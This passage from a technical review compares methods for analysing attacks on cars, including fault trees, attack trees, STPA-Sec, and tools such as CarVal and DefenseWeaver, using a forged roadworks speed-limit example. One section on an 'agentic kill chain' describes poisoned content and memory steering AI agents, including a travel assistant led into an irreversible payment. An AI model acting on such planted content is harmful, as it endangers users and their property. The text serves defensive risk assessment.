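A threat matrix lists attackers' goals (tactics) and the techniques for achieving each one. The best-known general example is MITRE ATT&CK. Mackay (2021) presented a draft automotive version for General Motors and noted that risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434 needed a model of how attackers behave. Auto-ISAC (2024), the car industry's group for sharing cyber threat information, launched the finished Automotive Threat Matrix in March 2024. According to the *Automotive Threat Matrix* site, the entries come from validated attacks and reproducible research.

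*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the matrix has 11 tactics and 85 techniques, but it names 13 tactics. Most of the tactics describe steps in an intrusion, such as gaining initial access or moving from one computer to another. "Manipulate Environment" and "Affect Vehicle Function" are closer to the subject of attack-chain analysis. VicOne's *Mapping Automotive Threats to Perform Threat Investigations* puts attacks on driver-assistance sensors under "Manipulate Environment".

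The matrix fits the roadworks message better than the seven steps do, because an attack does not need a technique from every column. The forged message would go under "Manipulate Environment" and the braking under "Affect Vehicle Function", with nothing in between. However, VicOne's techniques for affecting the vehicle include sending unintended control messages and altering messages on the car's internal network. In the roadworks example, every command inside the car is genuine, and the planner slows the car because it treats the forged speed limit as valid.

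An analyst can therefore use a matrix as a reminder to consider attacks on sensors, but not to determine whether a particular car's tracker, map or safety check would stop one.

### A kill chain for AI agents

*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) adapts the kill chain to AI agents that keep memory and carry out multi-step plans. Its four phases are based on the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a military model of decision-making.

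| Phase | What happens | Roadworks message in an agentic vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Infection (observe) | Malicious content enters the agent's context | The false limit reaches the Driving Strategy Agent |
| Cognitive Compromise (orient and decide) | The agent commits to a plan that serves the attacker | The agent proposes a lower speed |
| Agency Propagation (act) | The attack spreads to other agents | None |
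| Systemic Execution (impact) | The attack causes lasting harm | The car brakes and the car behind hits it |

This version is the closest to an attack chain because it follows false information through the agent's reasoning. It also allows for long delays between a false memory entry and its effect. All four phases apply to the planted-memory chain that Eslami and Yu describe, since the Personal Agent passes its distorted account of the user's wishes to the Driving Strategy Agent.

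In the roadworks example, the agent slows down because it reasons correctly from a false speed limit of 40 km/h, so "compromise" is a misleading word. A defence that looks for corrupted reasoning would not detect the problem.

The last phase does not include the safety check, the brakes or the following driver's reaction time. Piccardo and colleagues measure it by how much damage the attack does and how hard the damage is to undo. They test the framework on a constructed case in which a travel assistant ends up making an irreversible cryptocurrency payment. The case shows that the four phases can describe such an attack, but not how often an attack moves from one phase to the next.

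### Gates and cut sets

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The unwanted event, called the top event, is at the top of the diagram, and gates below it connect it to its causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The events at the bottom, which analysts do not break down further, are called basic events.

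In the roadworks example, the top event is the collision. It requires a false limit, a planner that adopts it, a safety check that passes the plan, hard braking, and a following car that fails to stop, so these go under an AND gate. The false limit can come from a forged message, a genuine message that was not cancelled, or a wrong map entry, so these three go under an OR gate.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The table shows the three minimal cut sets, with invented probabilities for one trip along the road. All three include the later links, whose values from the earlier calculation multiply to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0144.

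| Source of the false limit | Probability of the source | Probability of the cut set |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker sends a forged message, and the car accepts it | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.000072 |
| A contractor leaves a genuine message active | 0.002 | 0.0000288 |
| The map contains a wrong limit | 0.001 | 0.0000144 |
| Sum | | 0.0001152 |

Adding the cut sets' probabilities slightly overstates the probability of the top event, because two sources could occur on the same trip. If the sources are independent, the exact value is 0.00011496, or 0.2 per cent lower. The difference matters more when the probabilities are large.

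The cut sets can also be used to estimate how much a defence would reduce the total. Perfect authentication of senders would eliminate the forged message and reduce the total by about 62 per cent. If every limit were compared with the road signs the camera detects, all three cut sets would also include the failure of that comparison. A comparison that failed one time in ten would reduce the total by 90 per cent. An attack chain that starts with the forged message follows only one of the three routes, so it would not show that the comparison helps on all of them.

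A fault tree can also include ordinary software faults. Jing found 14 bugs in the software that passes plans to the controls in Baidu's Apollo. In simulation, the car sometimes failed to follow a correct plan through a turn. An analysis that starts from an attacker's distortion could easily overlook such faults.

### The wrong probability under an AND gate

An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, which is correct if the inputs are independent or if each probability is conditional on the earlier events. With conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.02, the gate gives 0.0072, the same as the chain rule.

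The mistake is to take a value from ordinary reliability data. Suppose a carmaker's logs show that the planner adopts a wrong speed limit on one trip in 1,000. An engineer who uses this rate for the planner's error gets

0.5 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.000009

which is 800 times too low. The rate of 0.001 may be perfectly accurate for ordinary driving, in which the planner almost always receives the correct limit. But the tree needs the probability that the planner adopts a false limit after the car has accepted it, which is 0.8 in this example. The two trees look identical on paper, so a reviewer should ask for the condition attached to each value.

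### One attacker, two sensors

Redundancy causes a similar problem. Suppose a camera and a lidar each give a wrong result 1 per cent of the time, and the car makes a dangerous mistake only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent of cases. If an error in the first sensor brings an error in the second half the time, the result is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

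or 0.5 per cent. The second sensor now reduces the risk by a factor of two instead of 100.

Safety engineers know this as common-cause failure and have a standard way to represent it. The beta-factor model assumes that a share *β* of each sensor's errors affects both sensors at once and that the rest are independent:

P(both wrong) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.5, this again gives about 0.5 per cent. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. Three independent sensors would fail together one time in a million, but three that share the weakness would still fail together in about 0.5 per cent of cases.

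Engineers can estimate *β* for accidental causes such as fog or a shared power supply. Past failures are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker will look for an input that misleads both sensors and use it when it does the most harm. Both *β* and *p* may therefore be much higher under attack than in ordinary driving. An analyst can instead add the attack to the tree as a separate event that leads to both errors, and measure how often it causes them.

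### Feedback, timing and memory

A standard fault tree records only whether events happen, not their order or the size and duration of an error. It also cannot contain a loop, because no event in the tree can be one of its own causes.

In the stop-sign attacks, a missed detection matters only at certain distances, so an event called "the detector misses the sign" is too vague. The analyst could replace it with "the tracker is not tracking the sign by the time the car must brake", but would then need a separate probability for each combination of speed and braking strength.

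Feedback is harder to represent. In the FusionRipper attack, false GPS positions led the software to reject correct lidar positions. A fault tree that required both "GPS wrong" and "lidar wrong" would give this attack a probability close to zero, since the lidar was right throughout.

Memory links trips that the fault tree treats as separate. This changes the chance of at least one crash, as in the shared-map case.

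Dynamic fault trees solve part of the problem by adding gates such as the priority-AND gate, which requires its inputs to occur in a particular order. Suppose the car always uses the latest limit it has received, so the forged message works only if it arrives after the camera has read the sign for 80 km/h. If both orders are equally likely, the priority-AND gate gives half the probability of an ordinary AND gate. But an attacker who can choose where to transmit can also choose the order, so the probability is no longer halved.

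A functional-dependency gate makes one event trigger others. It could represent the point at which the wrong position estimate makes the car ignore its lidar. It could represent the gradual growth of the error before that point only if the analyst divided the error into size ranges and treated each as a separate state.

Dynamic fault trees can take a lot of computation to solve. Engineers often solve them by listing the system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them. Twenty components that each either work or fail have more than a million combinations, even before the analyst considers the order of failures. Closed-loop simulation usually suits errors that grow continuously better.

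### Attack trees and attack-fault trees

An attack tree works back from an attacker's goal to the combinations of actions that would achieve it. The goal is at the root, with subgoals below it and individual actions at the ends of the branches. The tree uses the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree, but an OR gate represents a choice the attacker can make.

Suppose an attacker could plant a false speed limit either by radio, with a 0.3 chance of success, or through the map, with a 0.2 chance. An attacker who can try only one will choose the radio and succeed with probability 0.3. A fault tree's OR gate would give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is correct only if the attacker tries both and the attempts are independent.

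Analysts can also estimate the effort each action takes. They add the estimates under an AND gate and take the lowest under an OR gate. If the radio route takes 31 days of work and the map route takes 60, the attack takes 31 days. Even a perfect defence against forged messages, which closes the radio route, only about doubles the attacker's effort, to 60 days.

Attack trees usually end where the attacker's actions end. An attack-fault tree continues to the accident and includes deliberate actions and accidental failures. In the roadworks example, it could contain the forged message, a message the contractor had not cancelled, and a following car with worn brakes.

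It also removes the need to guess how often someone will attack. The analyst calculates the tree once with the attacker present and once without. If an attacker sends the forged message to every car, the probability of a collision is about 0.0072 per car. If nobody attacks, the other two sources still give a probability of about 0.000043. Both results depend on the same invented values. The second shows how safe the car is in ordinary use, and comparing it with the first shows how much an attacker could increase the risk.

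Attack-fault trees still have the weaknesses of static trees unless the analyst adds dynamic gates. They also need people who understand both attackers and failures. One expert Jing interviewed said the company's security engineers considered remote door opening critical, while other groups said it was not critical under the functional-safety rules. A shared diagram would make that disagreement visible but would not resolve it.

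### STPA-Sec

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyze accidents in which every component may work as designed. STPA-Sec extends it to deliberate attacks. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls the vehicle, which commands they give and what feedback they receive.

The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. For the command to slow down, the four standard possibilities are:

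- **Missing:** the planner does not slow the car for real roadworks.
- **Unsafe when given:** the planner orders hard braking for a false limit while another car is close behind.
- **Badly timed:** the planner slows the car so late that it has to brake hard.
- **Wrong duration:** the planner keeps the car at 40 km/h long after the roadworks have ended.

For each unsafe command, the analyst looks for reasons the command might be correct according to the controller's information. The planner might order hard braking because it is using a speed limit of 40 km/h, which could come from a forged message, an old message or the map. The safety check and the human driver are also controllers, so the analyst asks the same questions about them.

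STPA-Sec handles feedback better than a fault tree because its basic diagram is a loop. It also doesn't require a component to fail, so it suits an attack in which the planner, safety check and brakes all work as designed. Listing both missing and unnecessary braking keeps the analyst from solving one problem by causing the other. For example, a rule that made the car ignore all temporary limits would defeat the forged message but let the car drive into real roadworks at 80 km/h.

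The method does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show whether the forged message is more dangerous than an outdated map. The list of unsafe commands can also become very long, and its quality depends on whether the diagram includes the right controllers. For example, an analyst who omits the driver of the vehicle behind may never think of the collision.

### Building attack paths automatically

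Marques and colleagues note that ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for finding attack paths. Analysts can work down from a threat or up from known vulnerabilities, but both are slow by hand. Two recent tools automate the work.

Jing developed CarVal after interviews with 15 automotive security experts, who described a lack of automated tools. The user supplies the attacker's goal, the entry point, a list of vulnerabilities and a map of the car's internal network. CarVal then combines rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language. One rule, for example, states that an attacker can broadcast on an internal network if four conditions hold:

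- The attacker can run code on one of the car's computers.
- That computer is connected to the network.
- The network broadcasts every message to all connected devices.
- The computer has a flaw that permits unauthorised messages.

The researchers applied CarVal to five real cars and carried out five of its attack paths. One path, which they carried out on three cars, led from the web browser in the entertainment system, through the gateway that separates the car's networks, to the computer that controls the doors and windows. Three others ended at the same kind of computer, and the fifth ended with full control of the Autopilot computer in a Tesla.

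None of these paths describes what the car does on the road afterwards. CarVal can therefore supply evidence for the start of an attack chain that begins with an intrusion, but it adds little to one that begins with an altered sign. The lane-marking attack in the same thesis needed no access to the victim's internal network.

CarVal's risk score is also flawed because it can rise as a path gets longer. It multiplies feasibility values between 0 and 1 along the path, much like the chain rule, but it also multiplies impact values, which are all greater than 1. If every step has a feasibility of 0.8 and an impact of 1.5, each step multiplies the product by 1.2, so a path with five steps gets 2.5 and one with ten steps gets 6.2. The longer path gets the higher score even though it is less likely to succeed and may do no more harm.

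Other rules treat path length differently. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* rates an attack scenario by its least feasible technique, so ten steps with a feasibility of 0.8 each would still be rated 0.8. CarVal multiplies the feasibilities, which gives 0.11. An analyst who compares paths from two tools should first check that they use the same rule.

DefenseWeaver, the tool by Yang and colleagues whose scoring rule appeared earlier, builds attack trees with language models. One model generates attack methods for each component and connects them with AND and OR gates in a small tree. Another merges the small trees into a complete one and checks it, and a third scores the attacks. Two cars had the same route from the entertainment system to the door controls, but the tool found different attack methods for each because their software and ports differed.

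DefenseWeaver took 26 seconds per tree, compared with 36 minutes for a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers gave its trees 2.7 for novelty and the experts' trees 1.3. The logic scores were much closer, at 3.6 for DefenseWeaver and 3.4 for the experts. The scores are reviewers' opinions of the diagrams, so a path they consider novel may still fail on a real car.

Penetration tests on four cars provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues report that these tests confirmed 11 attack paths. In two of them, however, by their own description, the testers connected to a debugging port but could not read the firmware because it was protected. That leaves nine paths without such an obstacle. The two blocked paths show why an analyst should not count a plausible step as a success until someone has completed it.

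DefenseWeaver also discards any path that returns to a component the attacker has already compromised. This makes sense for an intruder, who gains nothing by taking over the same computer twice. Applying the same rule to an error like FusionRipper's would be a serious mistake, because that error grows by going around the same loop repeatedly.

### Choosing and combining the methods

For the roadworks example, a team could start with STPA-Sec, which would identify hard braking for a false limit as an unsafe command. An attack tree would then show the easiest way to plant that limit. Next, the team would test the attack chain to measure how the planner, the brakes and the following driver respond. It could then put the measured probabilities into an attack-fault tree with the uncancelled message and the wrong map entry.

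The methods have to use the same events. If the attack tree ends when the car receives the message, but the attack chain starts when the car accepts it, nobody has estimated the probability of acceptance. If both include acceptance, the team may count it twice. The conditions also have to match, so a collision rate from dry roads should not be used in a tree for icy roads.

Few teams will have time for every method. A team that knows little about the possible outcomes would gain most from STPA-Sec. If a team already has a specific attack and accident in mind, it can go directly to the attack chain and use a small fault tree to check for other routes to the same accident.

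| Method | When to use it | What it adds to the combined analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | An attacker has to break in and stay inside, or investigators are studying repeated attacks | The order of the attacker's steps and the defences at each one |
| Threat matrix | A team wants to check its list against known attacks | Techniques that the team may have overlooked |
| Attack tree | An attacker can choose between several routes | The easiest route and the effect of closing it |
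| CarVal or DefenseWeaver | The car's internal network is too complex to search by hand | Possible intrusion paths, which the team then has to test |
| Fault tree | Several causes can lead to the same accident | Minimal cut sets and a total probability |
| Dynamic fault tree | The order of events or a backup system matters | Probabilities that depend on sequence and time |
| Attack-fault tree | Deliberate actions and accidental failures combine | The risk with an attacker and without one |
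| STPA-Sec | Every component may work correctly and the result may still be unsafe | Unsafe commands, false beliefs behind them and missing feedback |
| Attack chain | A specific false input may change how the car or driver behaves | Measured conditional probabilities, error sizes and timing for each link |
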